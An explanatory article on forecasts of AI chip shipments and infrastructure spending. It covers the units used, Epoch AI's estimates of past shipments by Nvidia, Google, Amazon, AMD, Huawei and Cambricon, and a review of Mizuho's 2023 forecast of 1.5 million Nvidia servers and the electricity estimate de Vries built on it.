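# Forecasts of AI chip shipments and AI infrastructure spending

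## What a forecast of AI chip shipments counts

A forecast of AI chip shipments is an estimate of how many AI chips manufacturers will deliver in a future period, or of how much buyers will spend on them. An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, nearly all of it from data centres. AMD and Huawei sell rival accelerators, and Google and Amazon design their own. Axios, in *Nvidia's race to outpace physics*, cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's cumulative share of the market fell from 100% in early 2022 to 65% by the end of 2025. A forecast of Nvidia's sales therefore no longer covers the whole market.

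Chip companies, banks, market-research firms and research institutes publish forecasts of AI chip shipments. Some forecasts count dollars, and others count chips, servers, units of computing power or gigawatts of electricity. These units have no fixed conversion rate between them. For example, sales can double while the number of chips rises by a quarter and their total computing power triples.

### From design to data centre

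Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them. According to Nvidia's *Business*, the opening part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung produce the wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. Each copy, once cut out, is a die. An AI processor has to fetch huge amounts of data very quickly, so Nvidia also buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. This includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package using a method called CoWoS. Most advanced accelerators need this step, so packaging capacity limits how many of them anyone can make. People usually call the finished package "a GPU".

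Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the products. Some packages go into AI servers, which are computers that hold several accelerators each. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build many of these servers. But Nvidia's main product is now the NVL72 rack, a cabinet of 72 GPUs that work together closely enough to behave like one very large GPU.

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, that run the largest cloud data centres. They accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from industrial and enterprise customers and from AI clouds. The AI clouds include neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which are newer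 companies that mainly rent out AI chips. A rack can't run until it has a building, cooling and a grid connection.

Custom chips, which are made for one large buyer, take a similar route, but different companies manage it. *Methodology*, in which the research institute Epoch AI explains how it estimates chip sales, describes two cases. Google designs the overall architecture of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), while Broadcom does the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Amazon does more of the work on its Trainium chips in-house, through a chip designer it bought, and pays outside design firms less.

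A forecaster can count chips at any point along this chain, and the counts will differ because packages leave TSMC before Nvidia books a sale, and a chip may wait months between sale and first use. Epoch AI tries to count delivered chips, but it can be hard to tell which chips have been delivered. When Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", Epoch AI had to judge whether that meant delivered or running.

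### The five units

Dollar figures are the natural starting point because listed companies have to report them, but they include more than chips. The capital expenditure (capex) that hyperscalers publish covers buildings and power equipment as well as servers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is a closer measure of chip sales, but it includes the switches and cables that connect the chips, and Epoch AI finds that computing products have made up only 80–85% of it in recent years. The price of a chip also depends on what is sold with it. In one cost breakdown that Epoch AI cites, a complete server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs sold for about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone.

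Epoch AI converts computing revenue into a chip count by dividing it by an estimated average price. This count treats very different chips as equal. A Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 and has roughly two-thirds of the arithmetic speed of an H100, which sells for more than $20,000. The Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, has about a quarter of the H100's speed. A country or company could therefore ship more chips than its rival and still have much less computing power.

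Servers and racks are a third unit, which market researchers like because they can trace these machines through the companies that assemble them. The number of chips such a forecast implies depends on how many each server or rack contains.

The H100-equivalent is meant to put all chips on one scale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100. (8-bit numbers are a coarse but fast format common in AI.) By this measure, 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal a little over 900,000 H100-equivalents.

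H100-equivalents are the best unit for most purposes, but they measure peak arithmetic, which is only part of what makes a chip useful. When a model is answering users, the speed of the memory and of the links between chips often matters more. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100-equivalents may therefore understate growth in the amount of work the chips can do.

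Gigawatts measure the electricity that the chips draw, and the number of chips per gigawatt also changes from one generation to the next. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026), a note from a Taiwanese market-research firm, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 generation draws around 150 kilowatts and its successor, the VR200, about 225. One gigawatt can therefore power some 480,000 GPUs of the older generation or 320,000 of the newer, not counting cooling. Gigawatt figures can also be confusing because some leave out this overhead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the chips in its database at more than 15 million H100-equivalents and more than 10 gigawatts, but the gigawatts are for the chips alone, and the servers and buildings around them need more.

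### Two ways to miscount

The word "server" has changed its meaning. For years an AI server held eight GPUs, so forecasters multiplied the number of servers by eight. When Nvidia released its Blackwell generation, the trade publication The Next Platform described the 72-GPU rack as the new unit of performance, replacing the eight-GPU machine. A forecast of 100,000 "servers" could now mean 800,000 GPUs or 7.2 million. Readers can't always multiply by 72 either, because Nvidia planned to sell its next generation, Rubin, in both forms, as CRN Asia reported in *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

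The meaning of "GPU" has also changed. A Blackwell package contains two processor dies, and Nvidia has at times counted each die as a GPU. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that "Blackwell was named wrong" and that the company would count dies in future, according to *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* in Tom's Hardware. Nvidia therefore named the first Rubin rack "NVL144", although SemiAnalysis pointed out that it still had 72 packages. Nvidia later went back to "NVL72".

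Some important figures still use the old count, which is of dies rather than packages. Late in 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI takes the Blackwell figure to be a count of dies. A Blackwell package has two dies and a Hopper package has one, so this would mean Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages, a quarter fewer than Hopper, even though the Blackwell figure is 50% higher.

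### How growth in sales becomes growth in computing power

Revenue divided by price per chip gives the number of chips. Multiply that by performance per chip and the result is the computing power shipped. Since this holds in every year, it also holds for the change from one year to the next:

*growth in computing power = growth in revenue ÷ growth in price per chip × growth in performance per chip*

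Growth is expressed as a multiple, so a doubling is 2, not 100%. The table shows an example with invented numbers. The seller puts all its chips into eight-GPU servers in the first year and into 72-GPU racks in the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from chips | $100 billion | $200 billion | 2 |
| Price per chip | $25,000 | $40,000 | 1.6 |
| Chips shipped | 4 million | 5 million | 1.25 |
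| Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 4 million | 12.5 million | 3.1 |
| Electricity per chip | 1 kW | 1.5 kW | 1.5 |
| Total electricity | 4 GW | 7.5 GW | 1.9 |
| Servers or racks | 500,000 | about 69,000 | 0.14 |

Revenue doubled, and computing power grew by a factor of about 3.1 (2 ÷ 1.6 × 2.5). Someone who counted only boxes would have seen shipments fall by 86%.

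Although the identity is exact, its inputs are uncertain. Price is usually the most uncertain, because sellers rarely publish it and large buyers negotiate discounts. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200, a Blackwell product, sells for $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. For the same revenue, the low price implies 27% more chips than the high one. The average price can also change when no individual price does. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $2,700 for one of its older, smaller TPUs and about $12,000 for a recent large one, so a shift towards large TPUs raises the average price and can be mistaken for inflation. The revenue figure must also cover only chips. If sales of networking equipment are growing faster than sales of GPUs, total data-centre revenue will overstate the growth in GPUs.

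### Shipments and the installed base

Everything so far concerns the chips that companies ship in one year. The installed base is all the chips in use at a given date. It rises with each year's shipments and falls as owners retire old chips. Epoch AI thinks owners probably retire chips after three to six years.

Because of this, the base keeps growing for years after shipments level off. Suppose that each chip works for five years, and that manufacturers ship 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year, 2 million in the second, 4 million in the third and 8 million a year from then on. The base is 15 million at the end of year four, and 23, 30, 36 and 40 million at the end of the next four years. It then stays at 40 million, 2.7 times its size when shipments levelled off, because retirements match new shipments. Even if shipments fell, the base would keep growing as long as more chips arrived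 than owners retired.

The world's stock of AI computing power can keep growing quickly through a predicted "slowdown" in chip shipments. It could grow by half in a year of flat shipments, even though such a year would be very bad news for a chip company's shareholders.

### Nvidia's calendar

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. The $215.9 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2026) announced for fiscal 2026 covers the twelve months to 25 January 2026, almost all of which fell in 2025. Fiscal 2028, the subject of several current forecasts, runs from about February 2027 to January 2028. It therefore starts and ends nearly a year earlier than calendar 2028, so comparing it with a hyperscaler's spending in that calendar year would mismatch the periods.

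Nvidia (2026) noted in its August filing that fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, with 14 in the final quarter instead of the usual 13. At the October quarter's pace, one week of sales is about $9 billion, so the final quarter would show growth of nearly 8% even if weekly sales stayed flat. The first quarter of fiscal 2028 will then look weaker by comparison because it has 13 weeks again. Broadcom's fiscal year ends at a different time, around the start of November, so Epoch AI has to spread both companies' figures over calendar quarters before adding them up.

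### Who needs these forecasts

Investors are the main audience for these forecasts, but electricity planners also have a strong interest in them, because their equipment takes longer to arrive than a generation of chips stays current. TrendForce reports that some American data-centre projects face a wait of more than five years for a grid connection and that the largest transformers take four to five years to deliver. Planners have to commit to a number of gigawatts long before anyone knows which racks will use them. TrendForce expects the Rubin Ultra rack, due in the second half of 2027, to draw about 660 kilowatts, more than four times as much as a GB300 rack.

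People who forecast AI progress want chips counted in H100-equivalents, because computing power limits both how large a model developers can train and how many copies of it they can run. They care about the installed base at least as much as the year's shipments, because last year's chips still work.

For governments, chips are one of the few parts of AI that are physical and countable. American export controls already depend on technical measures such as a chip's total processing performance and memory bandwidth, so dollar forecasts are of limited help in judging which chips those controls will cover. Growth also determines how quickly a rule about new chips comes to cover the chips in use. In the invented example above, a rule that applied to every chip shipped from the start of year four would cover 8 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents in use by the end of that year, or just over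 half. If the government waited until the number in use had leveled off at 40 million, the rule would cover only a fifth of them after a year.

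## How many AI chips have been shipped: Epoch AI's estimates

Forecasting AI chip shipments requires a count of past shipments, which chip companies rarely publish. Epoch AI therefore estimates shipments for six chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It estimates that they had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power by the end of 2025, including more than 10 million in 2025. Most of this came from Nvidia, which discloses more than its rivals.

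### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI starts with the computing part of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue and subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services. In 2024, these services brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in total computing revenue.

Epoch AI then has to divide Nvidia's revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish this split, but its executives disclose much of it when they comment on quarterly results. Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of computing revenue the next quarter. The H20, a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China, brought in $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025, when the American government blocked its export. By the quarter to October, the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales.

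The last step, dividing each model's revenue by its price, involves most of the guesswork. For the GB200, the form in which Nvidia put its first Blackwell chips into NVL72 racks, SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack cost $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6million, or $36,000 per GPU. Epoch AI couldn't use these figures directly, because the price of a rack includes networking equipment, whose revenue Nvidia reports separately, and parts that Nvidia doesn't always supply. It thought the evidence pointed to $35,000–40,000 per GPU and widened this to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". For the GB300 it added 10–20%, which gives $38,000–49,000.

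For example, Nvidia reported $111.0 billion of computing revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, from February to October 2025. If 3% of that was software and cloud services, hardware brought in about $108 billion. At GB200 prices, that would be 2.6–3.3 million chips, but Nvidia also sold cheaper and more expensive models. The table uses Epoch AI's price ranges and a rough split of revenue between models, based on Epoch AI's notes about each quarter.

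| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips at the high and low price | Chips at the middle price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 350,000–460,000 | 400,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $14 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 470,000–640,000 | 550,000 |
| GB200 | $49 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 1.17–1.48 million | 1.32 million |
| GB300 | $40 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 0.82–1.05 million | 0.93 million |
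| Total | about $108 billion | | 2.8–3.6 million | 3.2 million |

The H20 accounts for 4% of the revenue but an eighth of the chips, so a small error in the revenue split can change the chip count considerably. The total range is also too wide, since reaching either end would require every price to be wrong in the same direction at once. Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a table of quarterly estimates from January 2026, gives 90% intervals instead. Its estimate for the third quarter of 2024 is 791,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval from 676,000 to 930,000.

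### The check against Nvidia's own count

Jensen Huang's figures from late 2025 imply that Nvidia shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China and after converting Blackwell dies to packages. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is only 2% below Huang's, but its Hopper estimate is about 8% higher than his and its Blackwell estimate is 15% lower.

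Rounding can't account for the Blackwell gap. A total of 2.54 million packages would be about 5.1 million dies, which rounds to 5 million, not 6 million, and Epoch AI points out that the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up. It suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. This would explain why its Hopper estimate is too high and its Blackwell estimate too low, but probably not the size of the Blackwell gap. At about $28,000 each, the 300,000 surplus Hoppers are worth some $8 billion, enough to buy around 210,000 Blackwells, which is less than half the shortfall of 460,000.

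The rest of the gap probably comes from prices. Epoch AI priced every Blackwell as a GB200 or GB300, but Nvidia also sold slightly cheaper standalone versions and the weaker B100. Epoch AI may also have overestimated the share of the expensive GB300, or Blackwell prices in general. Adding the $11 billion from the quarter to January 2025 to the rough figures above gives about $100 billion in Blackwell revenue by October. For 3 million chips, that averages $33,000 each, the bottom of the GB200 range. If $8 billion of the Hopper revenue actually came from Blackwell, the average would be $36,000, which is more plausible.

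The Hopper figure is a weaker test than it looks. Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to them, or roughly $30,000 each. Revenue from complete servers and from a lesser chip called the L40 could explain part of the difference. But Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records that in January 2026 the institute found a bug that had made its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than it intended. Fixing the bug raised its estimate above the number of Hoppers Nvidia had disclosed, so it raised its price assumptions again, and the total barely changed. It therefore partly fitted its Hopper prices to the number it was checking them against. The Blackwell comparison is fairer, and an error of 15% seems pretty good for a model that relies on press reports and analysts' guesses for its prices.

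### The other five designers

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates TPU shipments from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in fiscal 2025. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and Google's share of the $13 billion was probably around $12 billion. To get a price per TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, then applies a gross margin of 50–65% for Broadcom. Raising the assumed margin from 50% to 65% raises the price by 43% and cuts the estimated number of chips by 30%.

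The estimates also depend on which generations of TPU Google was buying. In January 2026, after talking to experts, Epoch AI concluded that Google switches from one generation to the next faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their combined computing power rose by 36%. Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also getting harder to isolate because, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has begun shipping a chip for OpenAI.

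The clearest case of a large error is Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon. In January 2026 Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips, with a central estimate of about 2.5 million. It based this on satellite images and company statements about two large data-centre sites, plus assumptions about how many Trainium2 chips were elsewhere. Amazon then announced a figure of 1.4 million. The error amounted to only about 4% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure in March and now estimates only how the chips were spread over time. It leaves out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

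Epoch AI uses much the same method for AMD as for Nvidia, but with worse data. AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data-centre business, which includes ordinary processors as well as its Instinct GPUs. The company disclosed that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024 but gave no comparable figure for 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, GPUs could have made up 25% to 40% of the segment's revenue, or $0.8–1.3 billion, and the main chip on sale might have cost $10,000 or $20,000.

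Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead combines other analysts' estimates. For 2025 it estimates 200,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, or about 530,000 H100-equivalents in total, with an interval from 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, since the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each chip, or about 390,000 H100-equivalents at the same conversion rates. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000 chips in total, though it may have covered only chips made entirely in China.

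Cambricon is the smallest of the six but has the best unit data, because its annual report for 2025 disclosed sales of 117,436 chips of all kinds. A few thousand of these were small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimated their number from their revenue and subtracted them, leaving about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators. These are equivalent to fewer than 30,000 H100s, though this figure is uncertain because published specifications for the chip differ.

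### Shares by designer

In January 2026 Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at over 60%, with Google and Amazon making up much of the remainder. The quarterly table shows how far these shares depend on the unit. These are its estimates for the third quarter of 2024, before the cut to the Trainium2 figures:

| Designer | Chips shipped | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
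|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,070,000 | 47% | 61% |
| Google | 560,000 | 25% | 13% |
| Amazon | 375,000 | 17% | 10% |
| AMD | 140,000 | 6% | 12% |
| Huawei | 110,000 | 5% | 3% |

Google shipped four times as many chips as AMD that quarter but only slightly more computing power, because most of its TPUs were small, cheap ones. Its newer TPUs are much more powerful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Google shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of roughly 2 million H100s. That was about 65% more chips and twice as much computing power as in the previous quarter. Google's share of new computing power is probably rising, since additions across the whole industry take about nine months to double.

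### How fast the total is growing

The best-known estimate from the database is that AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. A summary of the estimate, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold. Epoch AI fitted the trend to the computing power sold in each quarter, as its own words in Feedbagel's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* show, but people often quote the figure as the growth of the installed base. The distinction often doesn't matter, because when sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, total sales to date grow at the same rate.

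The growth rate hasn't been constant. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia was ramping up the H100, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The figure of 3.3-fold a year averages the boom and the slower period that followed. Epoch AI's older *NVIDIA chip production* estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which also suggests that 2023 was exceptional. A rate near 2.5 is therefore a better basis for extrapolating today. Over four years, growth of 3.3-fold a year compounds to a factor of 119, and 2.5-fold to a factor of 39.

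Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI says the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had only recently started shipping its new Rubin chips and had recorded no sales of them by the end of July 2026, so later updates may show growth picking up.

The most recent figure for the total is Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate that it grew 2.6-fold a year through the second quarter of 2026. Blackwell chips, which first shipped in late 2024, made up half of the total by that quarter, according to a Russian report on the data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If the total was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and grew steadily at 2.6-fold a year, it was about 32 million in mid-2026 and will be around 50 million at the end of the year. These two numbers are extrapolated from rounded figures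 and could easily be off by several million.

### What sales figures miss

Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, so its revenue-based estimates leave out chips that Nvidia or AMD has made but not yet sold. When it compares chip output with the supply of components, Epoch AI corrects for this using changes in the two companies' inventories.

Epoch AI's estimates include chips that a buyer has received but not yet switched on, which is probably the bigger problem for measuring how much computing power is in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a delay between when Nvidia books a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year and chips take an average of three months to go from sale to use, about 21% of all the computing power sold so far isn't running yet. With a six-month delay, the figure is 38%. Counting chips at the data centres would settle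 the matter, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, across 86 sites.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, but this makes little difference for now. Its quarterly table lists about 640,000 H100-equivalents sold between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2023. If all of those chips had stopped working after three years, the shortest lifespan Epoch AI considers likely, the total for mid-2026 would be about 2% lower. The omission will matter more as the large shipments of 2024 and 2025 reach that age, especially if growth has slowed by then.

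Finally, Epoch AI's estimates leave out some chip designers. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own accelerators, most of them probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft also has a custom chip, and start-ups such as Cerebras sell theirs to AI companies. Epoch AI thinks chips from all the omitted designers make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on most of these designers as limited and shallow.

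## The 2023 forecast of 1.5 million Nvidia servers a year by 2027

Epoch AI's counts of past shipments can be used to check older forecasts. One of the most repeated is that Nvidia would ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. This projection came from Vijay Rakesh, a stock analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, and Nvidia never published it as a plan. It became famous after a researcher used it to estimate how much electricity AI would consume.

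### From a client note to a journal

In a note to clients on 23 July 2023, Rakesh raised his price target for Nvidia's shares from $400 to $530. According to Business Insider's *Nvidia could mint $300 billion in AI revenues by 2027* (2023), he thought the company could earn around $300 billion from AI by 2027, and he told Dow Jones the day after the note that he expected $25–30 billion in 2023. The same day, MarketWatch, which Dow Jones owns, published an article by Emily Bary on the forecast.

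According to The FPS Review (2023), Rakesh expected Nvidia to ship about 100,000 AI servers in 2023 at $250,000–300,000 each. By 2027 it would ship 1.5 million at about $200,000 each, for a total of $300 billion. He expected Nvidia to have three-quarters of the market by then, which implies a market of 2 million AI servers. Mizuho expected AI servers to make up about 11% of all servers by 2027, which implies a total of about 18 million. The forecast was based on demand and, as the press described it, included no estimate of how many chips TSMC could package.

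*The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary in the energy journal Joule, brought the number to a much wider audience in October 2023. Alex de Vries was a PhD candidate in Amsterdam who had earlier studied Bitcoin's electricity use. He cited Bary's article for both the 100,000 and the 1.5 million, but didn't mention Rakesh or Mizuho in his text. He added that TSMC was short of CoWoS capacity and that a new packaging plant wouldn't start volume production until 2027. That is a reason to expect tight supply before 2027, but it doesn't imply any particular number of servers afterwards.

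De Vries presented the projection as a "more pragmatic" alternative to a scenario in which Google answered every search with a ChatGPT-like model. He thought that scenario was unlikely to happen quickly. It would have required 512,821 servers, cost about $100 billion and used as much electricity as Ireland.

Journalists made the forecast sound firmer than it was. De Vries had written that Nvidia "could be shipping" 1.5 million servers, though he also thought the supply chain was on track to deliver them. Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* reported that current trends were "set to lead to" that number, and Popular Science's *AI could consume as much energy as Argentina annually by 2027* said that Nvidia "currently is" on track for it. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, called the servers "chips", as Wallstreetcn's *Analyst* (2023) had in July.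 Taken literally, "chips" would understate the forecast by a factor of eight.

### De Vries's calculation

De Vries multiplied the number of servers by the maximum power draw of two Nvidia machines, the DGX A100 (6.5 kilowatts) and the DGX H100 (10.2 kilowatts). The 100,000 servers of 2023 would draw 650–1,020 megawatts and use up to 5.7–8.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. He called this "almost negligible" beside the 205 TWh that the world's data centres had historically used. For 2027 the same steps give:

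- 1.5 million × 6.5 kW = 9.75 GW, and over the 8,760 hours of a year, 85.4 TWh
- 1.5 million × 10.2 kW = 15.3 GW, or 134.0 TWh

Shipments rise fifteenfold in four years, almost doubling each year. Electricity use rises just as fast, because de Vries held the power draw of each server constant. His range therefore reflects only the difference between two machines that already existed in 2023, and doesn't allow for new products or for error in the number of servers. The lower figure was already out of date, since Epoch AI notes that sales of the A100 were at their "tail end" by September 2023.

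He noted that servers rarely run at full power all year, which would make actual consumption lower, but also that he had left out cooling and other overheads, which would make it higher. He told Scientific American that cooling adds about 10% at Google and 50% at an average data centre. At the average data centre, the two effects would cancel out if servers ran at two-thirds of their maximum power.

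The calculation also covers only one year's production, as DCD pointed out. If shipments had grown at a steady rate from 2023, Nvidia would have shipped about 2.9 million servers by the end of 2027, which together could use 168–263 TWh a year. Popular Science nevertheless presented 134 TWh as a figure for all the world's AI.

### Revenue passed the forecast early

Rakesh gave numbers only for 2023 and 2027, so the table fills in the years between by assuming constant growth from the middle of his 2023 revenue range. It compares the results with Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the fiscal year that best matches each calendar year.

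| Year | Servers | GPUs at eight per server | Forecast AI revenue | Actual data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 0.8 million | $27.5 billion | $47.5 billion |
| 2024 | 197,000 | 1.6 million | $50 billion | $115 billion |
| 2025 | 387,000 | 3.1 million | $91 billion | $194 billion |
| 2026 | 762,000 | 6.1 million | $165 billion | about $390 billion |
| 2027 | 1.5 million | 12 million | $300 billion | |

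The forecast was too low from the first year. The actual figure for fiscal 2027 includes an estimate for the final quarter. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in that quarter, which would bring its revenue for the last three quarters of the fiscal year to about $342 billion.

When Nvidia passed $300 billion a year depends on what counts as AI revenue. Data-centre revenue reached that pace in the quarter to April 2026, when it was $75.2 billion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*. Over the four quarters to October 2026, it came to about $334 billion. But Rakesh was forecasting sales of servers, not networking equipment. If computing products still make up 80–85% of data-centre revenue, they brought in only $267–284 billion in those four quarters and should bring in $310–330 billion over fiscal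 2027. Even on this stricter measure, Nvidia will have met the forecast by January 2027, about eleven months before the end of the forecast year.

Rakesh had become less optimistic by February 2025, when he expected Nvidia to earn $259 billion in AI revenue by 2027, according to Zafar (2025), in *NVIDIA Can Earn $259 Billion In AI Revenue By 2027, Believes Analyst*. A month earlier, Nvidia had lost close to $600 billion of its market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed cheap to train. The new forecast may cover slightly different products, but it was less accurate than his old one. He also forecast too little total revenue for the fiscal year that had just begun, expecting $196 billion when Nvidia went on to report $215.9 billion.

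### Servers and GPUs

The server forecast is much harder to judge now that Nvidia mainly sells racks. If a rack counts as one server, the forecast will be far too high. The bank Nomura expects 75,000 NVL72 racks in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026), and that is 5% of 1.5 million.

The forecast looks about right if servers are counted another way. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 2.37 million high-end AI servers in 2026, according to UDN's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵* (2026). It expects more than half to use Nvidia's chips and 42%, or about a million, to be NVL72s. A million NVL72 racks would contain 72 million GPUs, far more than anyone can make, so DIGITIMES is presumably counting the trays inside each rack, which hold four GPUs each. On this count, Nvidia's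 total for 2026 is about 1.2 million or more, and it would need to grow by at most a quarter to reach 1.5 million in 2027.

Converting the forecast to GPUs removes this ambiguity. At eight per server, 1.5 million servers hold 12 million GPUs, many more than the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells (counted as packages) that Nvidia shipped outside China in roughly the three years to October 2025. A DIGITIMES forecast from December 2026, which UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* describes, puts worldwide AI accelerator shipments at 15.8 million in 2026 and 26 million in 2027. In the forecast, Nvidia's shipments grow 11.7% in 2027 to about 8.6 million, or 33.1% of the total, which implies about 7.7 million in 2026.

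In 2026, Nvidia was ahead of the 6.1 million needed to stay on a steady path to 12 million in 2027, but DIGITIMES expects it to finish 2027 28% short of that target. DIGITIMES had just cut its 2027 estimate by 500,000 because of new American export rules and because customers such as Google are using more of their own chips. Its earlier estimate of about 9.1 million was also well below 12 million.

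Rakesh's revenue forecast was more accurate than his GPU forecast because his errors in volume and price roughly cancelled out. Nvidia is selling about a third fewer GPUs than he forecast for 2027, but at a price about 65% higher. He expected server prices to fall to the equivalent of $25,000 per GPU. Dividing Nvidia's likely computing revenue for fiscal 2027 by 7.7 million GPUs gives a little over $40,000.

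He was wrong about Nvidia's market share too. He considered 75% a conservative assumption, but DIGITIMES puts Nvidia's share of all accelerators at about half in 2026 and a third in 2027. His estimate of the total market was closer. It was 2 million servers in 2027, which implies 16 million accelerators if rivals' servers also held eight each. The industry is on course to ship almost exactly that many in 2026, a year earlier than he forecast.

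Measured by computing power, Nvidia roughly met the forecast even earlier. Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025. That is an annual rate of 11.8 million, nearly the 12 million in 1.5 million servers with eight H100s each. The comparison makes Nvidia look slightly better than it should, since Rakesh presumably didn't expect it to still be selling H100s in 2027. But anyone who used his forecast in 2023 to estimate future computing power, assuming the hardware of the time, would have predicted this level about two years too late.

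### The electricity figure was too low

The servers in de Vries's forecast drew 0.8–1.3 kilowatts per GPU. By TrendForce's whole-rack figures, a GB300 system draws about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU and its successor, the VR200, about 3.1. If Nvidia ships 8.6 million GPUs in 2027, they would draw 18–27 GW at full load, or 157–235 TWh over a year. Both ranges are entirely above de Vries's, even though they assume 28% fewer GPUs. At the new power levels, the 12 million GPUs in his forecast would draw 25–37.5 GW.

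If the 7.7 million GPUs for 2026 all drew as much power as a GB300, they would need about 16 GW, slightly more than the top of de Vries's range for 2027. This estimate is rough because some of those GPUs are Rubins, which draw more, and others are in smaller machines that draw less. Like de Vries's, it leaves out cooling and assumes that every machine runs at maximum power.

The weakest step in his calculation was the assumption that power per server would stay constant. He warned that more efficient hardware might raise total consumption by encouraging people to use more AI. But a new chip can also draw more electricity than the chip it replaces, even if it does more work per unit of electricity.

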